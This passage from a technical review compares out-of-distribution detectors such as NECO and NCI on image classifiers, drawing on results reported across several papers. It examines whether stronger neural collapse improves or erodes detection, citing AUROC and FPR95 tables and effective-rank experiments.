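The definition cannot explain the smaller differences in AUROC. In the first paper, NECO led the energy score by 1.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.0 on SVHN. In the second, it trailed by 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 and led by 0.5 on SVHN. The checkpoint and the choice of d are plausible causes.

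Another possible cause is the MaxLogit factor. Ben Ammar and colleagues introduce it as a correction for vision transformers and do not say whether their ResNet-18 score includes it. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, their NECO results are within 0.2 points of NuSA's on both OOD datasets and far from MaxLogit's, so they may have used the ratio alone.

### Results on transformers

Liu and Qin also tested NCI on two transformers trained on ImageNet, using the same five OOD datasets as for the ResNet-50. On a ViT-B/16, Scale had the highest average AUROC, 94.1%, followed by NCI with 93.6%, ViM with 93.3%, ASH with 93.1% and KNN with 91.4%. On a Swin v2, NCI had the highest average, 81.0%, compared with 76.7% for Scale, 75.8% for ViM and 56.6% for ASH.

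This section gives the ViT averages as printed, because the individual results appear to contain a copying error. In five of the six rows, the AUROC for textures is identical to the one for OpenImage-O. The printed average for NCI implies about 90.8% on textures, which is close to the 90.8% in ViM's row, the only row where the two results differ. The averages therefore probably come from the correct values.

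These tests did not include NECO, so NCI and NECO can only be compared indirectly, by their leads over ViM. On the same five OOD datasets, Ben Ammar and colleagues found that NECO led ViM by 0.2 points on their ViT and by 3.0 on their SwinV2. NCI's leads were 0.3 and 5.3 points. This slightly favours NCI, especially as NECO benefited from a separate d for each test set, but the checkpoints differed.

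The choice of checkpoint can affect results more than the choice of detector. Scale's AUROC, averaged over the same five OOD datasets, is 94.1% on Liu and Qin's ViT-B/16, 68.6% on the ViT-B that Kim and Yoon used, and 71.5% on the one in *CORE*. A claim that a detector works well "on ViT-B" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the exact weights.

How a network is trained can also matter more than the choice between good detectors. In Liu and Qin's tests, training a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with T2FNorm, a method designed for OOD detection, raised NCI's average AUROC from 88.8% to 92.7% on near-OOD data and from 91.3% to 97.6% on far-OOD data.

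### Near-OOD and far-OOD data

Results differ between near-OOD and far-OOD data, which averages over all the OOD datasets don't show. The next table gives the gains of NECO and NCI over softmax confidence in Liu and Qin's tests, in points of AUROC. The near-OOD sets are SSB-hard and NINCO for ImageNet, and Tiny ImageNet and the other CIFAR set for the CIFAR networks.

| Network and ID data | NECO, near | NECO, far | NCI, near | NCI, far |
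|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −1.2 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | +2.2 | +2.0 | +2.6 | +5.4 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | +2.3 | +4.9 | −0.1 | +15.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | +2.6 | +5.6 | +2.7 | +10.3 |

NCI's large gains are all on far-OOD data. On near-OOD data, it never gained more than 2.7 points, and NECO did about as well or better on two of the four networks. This may be because images from closely related classes activate many of the same features as images from the known classes. Their feature vectors would then be nearly as long and as well aligned, so neither of NCI's two terms could separate them well.

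NECO's 0.9-point far-OOD advantage over softmax on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 comes entirely from MNIST, where NECO scored 96.1% and softmax scored 92.6%. On the other three far-OOD datasets, both averaged 90.1%.

On the ImageNet ResNet-50, NECO was much worse than ViM at detecting textures, although both use principal components. ViM reached an AUROC of 98.0%, KNN 97.1% and NCI 96.6%, while NECO reached 89.2%, barely more than the energy score's 88.7%. A large residual can outweigh high logits in ViM's score, but the ratio in NECO's product has to fall a long way to do so.

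The hardest case for both scores is a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. In the NECO paper, NECO scored 5.1 points below softmax on a ResNet-18. On the DenseNet, NCI scored 69.8%, 4.3 points below softmax at 74.1%. fDBD did best on that network with 75.8%, so a method that measures alignment with the class weights can work on this data. NCI's norm term may be partly responsible for its lower score, since fDBD has no such term.

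On both networks, the detector with the best near-OOD average did not use the simplex frame. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, Scale scored 81.4%, compared with 78.7% for NCI and 78.6% for NECO. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, KNN scored 90.6%, compared with 88.8% for NCI and 86.9% for NECO.

Ben Ammar and colleagues also reported their transformer results separately for near-OOD and far-OOD data, using the same ImageNet test sets. NECO had the best FPR95 in all six combinations of network and data type, but the best AUROC in only one, the ViT on far-OOD data. On near-OOD data, ViM had a slightly higher AUROC than NECO on the ViT (90.7% against 90.5%), and softmax confidence had a higher AUROC than NECO on SwinV2 (74.5% against 74.3%) and DeiT (74.9% against 73.2%).

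For far-OOD data on DeiT, the Mahalanobis detector averages 86.5% and beats NECO, which averages 84.1%. The paper prints an average of 42.4% for Mahalanobis, but that figure includes two results that belong to a version of ASH. The 86.5% average uses the correct values from another table in the same paper.

The ViT's strong near-OOD results also call for caution, because the network was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which includes the SSB-hard classes. This may have made those classes easier to separate. Pretraining alone does not guarantee a high score, however. SwinV2 had the same pretraining, but NECO reached only 70.6% on SSB-hard with it, compared with 87.5% with the ViT.

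### Comparisons published in 2026

Kim and Yoon compared MahaVar with several baselines, including NCI. On ImageNet, averaged over five OOD datasets and three networks (ResNet-50, Swin-B and ViT-B), NCI came fifth with an AUROC of 85.2%, behind MahaVar (88.6%), Mahalanobis++ (87.7%), NNGuide (86.4%) and ViM (85.9%). Softmax confidence reached 80.8%. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to the nearest training features.

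NCI's results differed between near-OOD and far-OOD data much as they did in Liu and Qin's tests. NCI beat softmax by 6.8 points on far-OOD data but by only 0.9 on near-OOD data, and it was 1.3 points worse than softmax on SSB-hard.

NCI also came fifth on both CIFAR sets, with 90.4% on CIFAR-10 and 81.4% on CIFAR-100. KNN led on CIFAR-10 with 91.8%, and MahaVar led on CIFAR-100 with 83.8%. NCI's results were identical with and without the norm term, so tuning must have reduced the term to almost nothing on both sets.

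NCI held up better than Scale across architectures, which supports Liu and Qin's argument that NCI's strength is its consistency. Scale averaged 74.2% over the three ImageNet networks, with 63.6% on Swin-B and 68.6% on ViT-B. This implies about 90.4% on ResNet-50, almost exactly what Liu and Qin found. Scale is therefore excellent on ResNet-50 but worse than softmax confidence on average, while NCI is fairly good overall.

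NECO did worse in *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own detector averages the cosines between an input's features and the class means in several layers of the network. The comparison used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and five OOD datasets: the scene collections iSUN, LSUN and Places, plus iNaturalist and textures. NECO's average AUROC was 87.1%, compared with 89.4% for ViM, 90.8% for softmax confidence and 95.0% for the new detector.

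*CORE* compares its detector with sixteen others, but not with NECO or NCI. Kim and Yoon's main tables include NCI but not NECO, while Gul and colleagues tested NECO but not NCI. The main sources for a direct comparison of the two are therefore still Liu and Qin's results and a separate benchmark by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier that ranks many detectors.

In each of these papers, the proposed method comes first in at least one main average. NECO leads on the ViT and on CIFAR in its own paper, NCI in Liu and Qin's combined average, MahaVar on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, CORE across its five settings, and Gul and colleagues' detector on their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The same methods often do worse when others run them. For example, NECO beat softmax by 2.7 points in its own paper but lost to it by 0.5 points in Liu and Qin's, both on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100 and SVHN as OOD data.

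This can happen without bad faith, because researchers know how to set up their own method better than competing ones, and a new detector that doesn't outperform existing ones is unlikely to be published. The choice of test sets and networks can also favor the new method.

The treatment of the baselines can matter just as much:

- KNN had an AUROC of 44.8% on the ViT-B in *CORE* when it could use only 1% of the training images, and 77.8% when it could use all of them. The main comparison in that paper uses the 1% setting.
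- The Mahalanobis detector averaged 69.4% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 in Liu and Qin's table and 88.1% in Kim and Yoon's. Liu and Qin describe a version that can combine several layers and add noise to the input, whereas Kim and Yoon used only the last feature layer.

Both differences are much larger than the one or two points that usually separate the leading detectors. Results from papers that propose neither NECO nor NCI are therefore better evidence about them than the results in each method's own paper, though researchers have less reason to carefully tune methods they did not propose.

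### Running time

Liu and Qin measured the time to process one image, including the network itself, on a Tesla T4 graphics processor. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, softmax confidence took 0.53 milliseconds, NCI 0.54, NECO and ViM 0.70 each, and KNN 1.95. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, softmax took 6.85 milliseconds, NCI 6.84, Scale 7.01, ASH 7.02, and NECO and ViM 9.55 each. (The KNN time for ImageNet, 10.31, comes from another paper.)

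NCI thus adds almost no time, while NECO added about a third to the total time on both networks. Liu and Qin attribute NECO's extra time to the matrix multiplication that projects the feature onto the principal components. But even if NECO kept all 2,048 components of a ResNet-50's features, the projection would take about 4 million multiplications. The network itself takes roughly 4 billion, so the arithmetic of the projection can't explain an extra 2.7 milliseconds.

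The delay more likely comes from the implementation, such as moving data between processors. *CORE* reports that computing ViM's score on a ResNet-50 takes only about 0.01 milliseconds per image, excluding the time to run the network and using a faster graphics processor. ViM's projection is about as large as NECO's, so an efficient version of NECO should also add very little time.

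## Whether stronger collapse makes these scores work better

If NECO and NCI work because of the simplex frame, both scores should work better as a network's features get closer to it. Two groups strengthened collapse during training and found that detection improved, but they used other scores. Later work suggests that collapse can also remove the differences a detector relies on.

### Early collapse through L2 normalisation

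*Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2022) made one change to standard ResNets, dividing each feature vector by its Euclidean (L2) length so that the last layer could use only the vector's direction. It tested the change on the benchmark from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), which scores an input by how densely in-distribution (ID) features surround its own feature.

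The normalised networks collapsed earlier in training and detected OOD inputs substantially better. They matched or beat the benchmark's detection and accuracy in a small fraction of the training time, and their worst result over several random starts also improved. A follow-up, *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2023), reports competitive results after 60 epochs for a ResNet-18 and 100 for a ResNet-50.

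Later papers summarise the 2022 finding in opposite ways. Ben Ammar and colleagues cite it as evidence that collapsed models detect OOD inputs better, while Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence that features close to collapse make detection harder and that normalisation partly corrects this. The 2022 paper supports the first reading, since it calls early collapse "an effect linked to better OoD performance", though it adds that collapse need not be the only mechanism.

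The follow-up may explain the second reading. In it, Haas and colleagues argue that normalisation frees feature lengths from the constraints of collapse, which preserves more information about the input. Normalisation therefore changes both the timing of collapse and the role of feature length, and we can't tell from the experiment which change improved detection.

Neural collapse is easy to confuse with "feature collapse". In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, feature collapse means that some OOD inputs get the same features as ID inputs, which makes them undetectable by definition. Neural collapse concerns only ID features. In the three-class example, every ID feature could equal its class mean while an OOD input had the feature b, far from all three means.

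### Controlling collapse within one network

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, varied collapse between the layers of a single network. They trained a VGG17, a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Each network had two parts below its classifier:

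- The encoder, which makes up most of the network, had an extra penalty that spreads features apart and so weakens collapse.
- The projector, two further layers, had fixed weights in the shape of a simplex frame and an L2 normalisation step, both meant to strengthen collapse.

They computed the energy score from each part on eight OOD datasets, including NINCO and photographs of birds, flowers and aircraft. To measure how well the features generalise to new data, they also trained a new classifier on them to recognise the classes in those datasets. In the table, a lower NC1 value means tighter clusters, and the last column is the new classifier's error.

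| Network | Part | NC1 | FPR95 (%) | Error on new classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.18 | 87.6 | 41.9 |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.39 | 65.1 | 66.4 |
| ResNet-18 | Encoder | 1.76 | 86.2 | 47.7 |
| ResNet-18 | Projector | 0.34 | 69.7 | 63.1 |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.77 | 90.9 | 52.6 |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.75 | 83.2 | 63.5 |

In each of the three networks, the more collapsed part detected OOD inputs better and generalised worse. Across the layers of a VGG17, the strength of collapse correlated at 0.77 with detection and −0.60 with generalisation.

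The projector also comes later in the network and classifies ID images more accurately, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of collapse. Two tests on the VGG17 projector isolate it better because they leave the projector's position unchanged. Fixing the projector's weights instead of training them lowered NC1 from 0.50 to 0.39 and FPR95 from 74.0% to 65.1%, though it also improved ID accuracy. Adding L2 normalisation lowered NC1 from 0.58 to 0.39 and FPR95 from 68.9% to 65.1%, with almost no change in accuracy. In both tests, detection improved even though NC3 got worse, meaning that the class means and weight vectors were less closely aligned.

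Several other results do not follow the trend:

- A projector with one layer instead of two had slightly tighter clusters (NC1 of 0.375 against 0.393), but its FPR95 was 87.4% instead of 65.1%.
- An ordinary ViT-Tiny had tighter clusters than the modified one (2.47 against 2.75) but a higher FPR95 (90.2% against 83.2%).
- An ordinary VGG17 had an NC1 of 0.77, far below the 2.18 of the modified network's encoder, yet its FPR95 was 94.9%, compared with 87.6% for the encoder.

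Random guessing gives an FPR95 of 95%, so the energy score was close to chance on the ordinary VGG17 and worse than chance on the ordinary ResNet-18 (97.4%), possibly because Harun and colleagues trained their networks with softened labels, which can make the energy score unreliable. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to this score and training recipe. Harun and colleagues did not test NECO or NCI.

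Weaker collapse in the encoder also helped detection in the projector. The spreading penalty lowered the projector's FPR95 from 67.5% to 65.1%. Replacing batch normalisation in the encoder with group normalisation lowered the projector's FPR95 from 69.5% to 65.1% and raised the encoder's NC1 from 1.40 to 2.18. Detection thus worked best when collapse occurred in the projector, after an encoder that had kept more varied features.

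Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, found a small effect in the opposite direction. Adding center loss, which pulls features toward their class means, to a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 improved classification but lowered average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. Ray suggests that overly tight clusters distort the covariance that a Mahalanobis detector uses. This is weak counterevidence because the difference is only about one point and the detector included a small network trained on images from SVHN, one of the three OOD test sets.

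### Collapse metrics and detector rankings

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured collapse in many trained networks instead of manipulating it. Their main collection contains 280 VGG-13s, which are convolutional networks trained from scratch, and 40 ViTs fine-tuned from pretrained weights. The ID datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and SuperCIFAR-100, which groups the CIFAR-100 images into 20 broader classes. The VGG-13s come from three training methods, one with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and two with losses that let the network signal low confidence or abstain.

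They measured how far each OOD dataset was from the ID data in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the datasets into near, mid and far. SVHN, for example, is mid for the CIFAR networks and far for the TinyImageNet ones.

Eight metrics describe how close each network is to collapse. Six test whether the class means, and separately the weight vectors, have equal lengths, equal angles between them, and cosines of −1/(C − 1). The other two measure the scatter within classes and the mismatch between class means and weight vectors.

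The researchers ranked 22 detectors by two measures of how many wrong inputs a detector accepts as its threshold loosens. They then used Friedman and Conover tests, which compare ranks instead of raw scores, to identify the groups of detectors that did not differ significantly from the top-ranked one. The table shows which detectors appeared most consistently in these groups.

| Shift | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
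|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, MaxLogit, NNGuide | No consistent winner |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual length, ViM |

Here, CTM is the largest cosine between a feature and any class's weight vector. Kernel PCA reconstruction error measures how much of a feature is lost when a nonlinear version of PCA compresses it. pNML measures how easily the last layer could fit the input with any label.

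On the VGG-13s, CTM and energy were among the three most frequent winners for all three training methods, and fDBD was among them for two. NECO, NNGuide and NCI came next. On the ViTs, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier don't list NECO or NCI among the leading detectors for any shift.

NECO's absence there is surprising because Ben Ammar and colleagues got their best results with a ViT. A ViT's features also have roughly equal lengths, so NECO's ratio and the length of the residual should rank inputs almost identically if they use the same subspace and origin. Residual length did well on far-OOD data, so NECO probably did worse because of its choice of subspace or origin, or because it multiplies the ratio by MaxLogit.

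The ViTs were much less collapsed than the VGG-13s, especially in the match between class means and weight vectors. The mismatch metric is

2 − 2 × (cosine between the matrix of weights and the matrix of centred class means)

It ranged from 0.03 to 0.13 for the VGG-13 datasets (cosines of 0.94 to 0.98) and from 0.85 to 1.27 for the ViT datasets (cosines of only 0.37 to 0.57).

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that scores based on class prototypes or decision boundaries work better when collapse is stronger, while scores based on gradients or on the shape of the feature distribution work better when it is weaker. CTM fits this conclusion, because it did best on the TinyImageNet VGG-13s, which had the tightest clusters. The boundary score fDBD fits less well, because it did best on the CIFAR-100 VGG-13s, whose class means and weights matched less closely than on any other VGG-13 dataset.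 Most of the difference in collapse is between VGG-13s and ViTs, which also differ in architecture and pretraining.

A Mantel test avoids that problem by comparing networks only within one architecture and training method. It measures how much each pair of model configurations differs in collapse metrics and in detector rankings, then correlates the two sets of differences. For the three VGG-13 training methods, r was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.37, and for the ViTs it was 0.70. Random reshuffling rarely produced values that high (p ≤ 0.002). After a correction for ID performance, the correlations were still between 0.32 and 0.59.

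The number of classes, C, may explain some of this association. In three of the four groups, the metric most closely associated with rankings was how far the cosines between weight vectors depart from −1/(C − 1). For the VGG-13s, this departure falls from 0.25 with ten classes to 0.14 with 20 and 0.07 with 100 or 200. After a further correction for the ID dataset to address this, the association remained significant in three of the four groups.

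The metrics also had some predictive value. The researchers used the VGG-13s to train their model to predict which detectors would be competitive, then applied it to ResNet-18s, where it recommended about eight of the 22 detectors per network. The best recommended detector came closer than CTM to the best of all 22, with a gap 55% smaller on near-OOD data, 75% smaller on mid-OOD data and 80% smaller on far-OOD data.

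Much of that gain comes from having eight attempts. Random shortlists of the same size also reduced the gap, by 30%, 61% and 44%. On 47 ImageNet models and on the ViTs, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones, so the method worked well only between similar convolutional networks.

### Why rankings do not show orthogonality

All eight metrics come from training images and classifier weights, so none of them measures where OOD features lie. A score can also rise in the rankings while getting worse at detection. Suppose the energy score has an AUROC of 92% and CTM 88% on a weakly collapsed network, and they fall to 80% and 85% on a strongly collapsed one. CTM moves from second place to first although its AUROC has dropped. The Mantel correlation would be high here too, because it measures whether rankings change along with collapse, not whether detection improves.

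Even if stronger collapse did improve detection, the tightening of ID features around their class means would explain it more simply than orthogonality. Suppose every OOD input in the three-class example has the feature c, midway between classes 1 and 2. As ID features tighten, their cosines with the weight vectors approach 1, while c stays at 0.5. CTM and pScore then separate the two groups more and more cleanly, even though c lies entirely inside the class plane and so gets a perfect score from NECO's ratio throughout.

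If OOD features were instead orthogonal to the frame, collapse should help NECO's ratio about as much as it helps CTM. CTM ranked higher than NECO on the strongly collapsed VGG-13s, which is weak evidence against orthogonality.

Another experiment in the benchmark also suggests this. Before computing a score, the researchers projected each feature onto the leading principal components of the ID data, which discards most of what lies outside the ID subspace. On the convolutional networks, this improved CTM, fDBD and NNGuide in 70% to 80% of comparisons. If OOD features differed from ID features mainly outside that subspace, the projection should have made these detectors worse.

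### How collapse could erase the signal

If a network keeps only the directions it needs to separate its known classes, an unfamiliar input cannot differ from known ones in any other direction. NECO's ratio would then approach 1 for every input, and multiplying it by MaxLogit would give MaxLogit alone. The weight-decay theorem of Lanzillotta and colleagues describes a related process, in which the mean feature of an unknown class shrinks toward zero outside the class-mean subspace.

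Yang and colleagues argue that this danger is greatest when all the training images come from one domain, such as microscope slides, because training then tends to suppress the features that all the classes share.

They measured this with the effective rank, which counts how many directions share the variance of the ID features:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

where p_i is the share of the variance along principal component i. If k directions share the variance equally, the effective rank is k, so a fully collapsed network with C classes has an effective rank of C − 1.

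The table shows their results for ResNet-50s with 2,048 feature dimensions, trained on eight single-domain datasets. The OOD images come from other domains, such as digits, textures, scenery and chest X-rays. FPR95 here is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images.

| Training images | Frame dimensions (C − 1) | Effective rank | Energy FPR95 (%) | NCI FPR95 (%) | Mahalanobis FPR95 (%) |
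|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 5 | 5.2 | 70.7 | 24.8 | 12.7 |
| Kidney tissue | 4 | 5.3 | 79.2 | 35.7 | 3.7 |
| Satellite images | 6 | 8.1 | 50.1 | 57.0 | 13.7 |
| Clothing | 6 | 6.2 | 15.8 | 38.6 | 6.3 |
| Food | 66 | 65.3 | 62.9 | 65.4 | 52.2 |
| Yoga poses | 3 | 4.5 | 34.1 | 32.4 | 30.2 |
| Waste | 5 | 79.0 | 35.0 | 30.4 | 14.5 |
| Rocks | 4 | 307.9 | 70.6 | 64.2 | 46.5 |

In six of the eight networks, the effective rank was close to the size of the frame. It was far higher in the waste and rock networks, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the variety of images within each class.

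To restore the lost directions, they added a second training task. The network had to predict those parts of another model's features that do not separate the known classes. The other model was DINOv2, which its developers had trained on many kinds of images. The effective rank rose from 5.2 to 12.1 for colon tissue and from 8.1 to 15.9 for satellite images, while NCI's FPR95 fell from 24.8% to 5.9% and from 57.0% to 14.2%. Averaged over all eight datasets, NCI's FPR95 fell from 43.6% to 28.1%. (The paper prints 44.8% for the first figure, but its individual results average 43.6%.)

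On new classes from the same domain, NCI's FPR95 improved only from 75.9% to 71.3%. Sensitivity to other domains helps little in detecting new classes. On DINOv2's unmodified features, for example, a Mahalanobis detector had an FPR95 of 1.1% for images from other domains but 81.2% for new classes from the same domain.

The improvement does not prove that the low rank was the cause, because the extra task also gave the network knowledge from a model trained on far more varied images. The gains also did not match the changes in rank. For yoga poses, the effective rank rose tenfold, from 4.5 to 47.0, but NCI's FPR95 worsened slightly to 34.7%. On clothing, the energy score's FPR95 rose from 15.8% to 53.7%.

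Ordinary fine-tuning avoids this complication. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a DINOv2 model on a single domain, its effective rank fell during training while FPR95 tended to rise.

Across datasets, however, both detectors had a lower average FPR95 on the low-rank networks. NCI averaged 42.3% on the six low-rank networks and 47.3% on the other two, and the Mahalanobis detector averaged 19.8% and 30.5%. The datasets differ in difficulty and size, so these averages do not show that low rank helps, but they make it unlikely that rank alone determines performance.

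The kidney-tissue network shows that collapse can weaken a signal without erasing it. On the same features, the energy score had an FPR95 of 79.2% and the Mahalanobis detector had 3.7%. In a collapsed network, the logits ignore directions outside the class-mean subspace, so the energy score can't use differences in those directions. The Mahalanobis detector divides by the ID variance in each direction, so even a small difference counts if ID features vary even less in that direction. OOD features still had a larger average component outside the main ID subspace than ID features did in 28 of the 30 data splits from the six low-rank datasets.

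Attempts to prevent feature collapse in other settings have had mixed results. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports that limiting how much a network can shrink or stretch the distances between inputs can improve detection on simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but does not help significantly on more complex ones. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* reports that feature collapse occurs in networks trained with normalised logits, and that adding a loss term based on feature distances improves many post-hoc detectors.

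### Whether the findings conflict

The findings are compatible because collapse can change two quantities that affect detection in opposite ways: the scatter of ID features and the difference between ID and OOD features. Suppose a score follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in both groups, and the group means are δ apart. Then AUROC is

Φ(δ / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If δ equals σ, AUROC is 0.76. Halving σ while δ stays the same raises it to 0.92. But if δ also drops to a quarter of its original value, AUROC falls to 0.64. Collapse improves detection only if it reduces the ID scatter faster than it reduces the difference.

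The studies also measure collapse differently. The usual NC1 measure ignores all scatter outside the class-mean subspace, because the pseudo-inverse Σ_B† in its formula is zero there. If the ID features in the three-class example varied within each class only in the third coordinate, NC1 would be zero however widely they spread. A low NC1 in the networks of Harun and colleagues therefore does not mean that the scatter outside the subspace has disappeared. The effective rank does include that scatter, but it can be low even when the classes do not form tight clusters. In the yoga network, 65% of the variance was within classes, despite an effective rank of 4.5.

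The degree of collapse differs too. For the tissue, satellite, clothing and food networks, the variances that Yang and colleagues report imply an NC1 of at most about 0.06, if the class means form a frame. The VGG17 and ResNet-18 projectors in Harun and colleagues' table had NC1 values of 0.39 and 0.34. So moderate collapse may help by tightening ID clusters, while extreme collapse may hurt by removing other directions.

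Differences in the training data are at least as plausible an explanation. ImageNet-100 has varied classes, so features that separate them also respond to many other kinds of image. Its frame also has 99 dimensions in which an unfamiliar input can be misaligned, while the colon-tissue frame has five. A network trained only on tissue could therefore fail to flag a street photograph as unfamiliar even if its collapse were no stronger than an ImageNet network's.

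Separating these explanations would require comparing networks that have the same architecture and training data but different degrees of collapse, and measuring the ID scatter and the ID-OOD difference separately for NECO and NCI. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier propose controlled training of this kind to test causation, which their correlations cannot establish.
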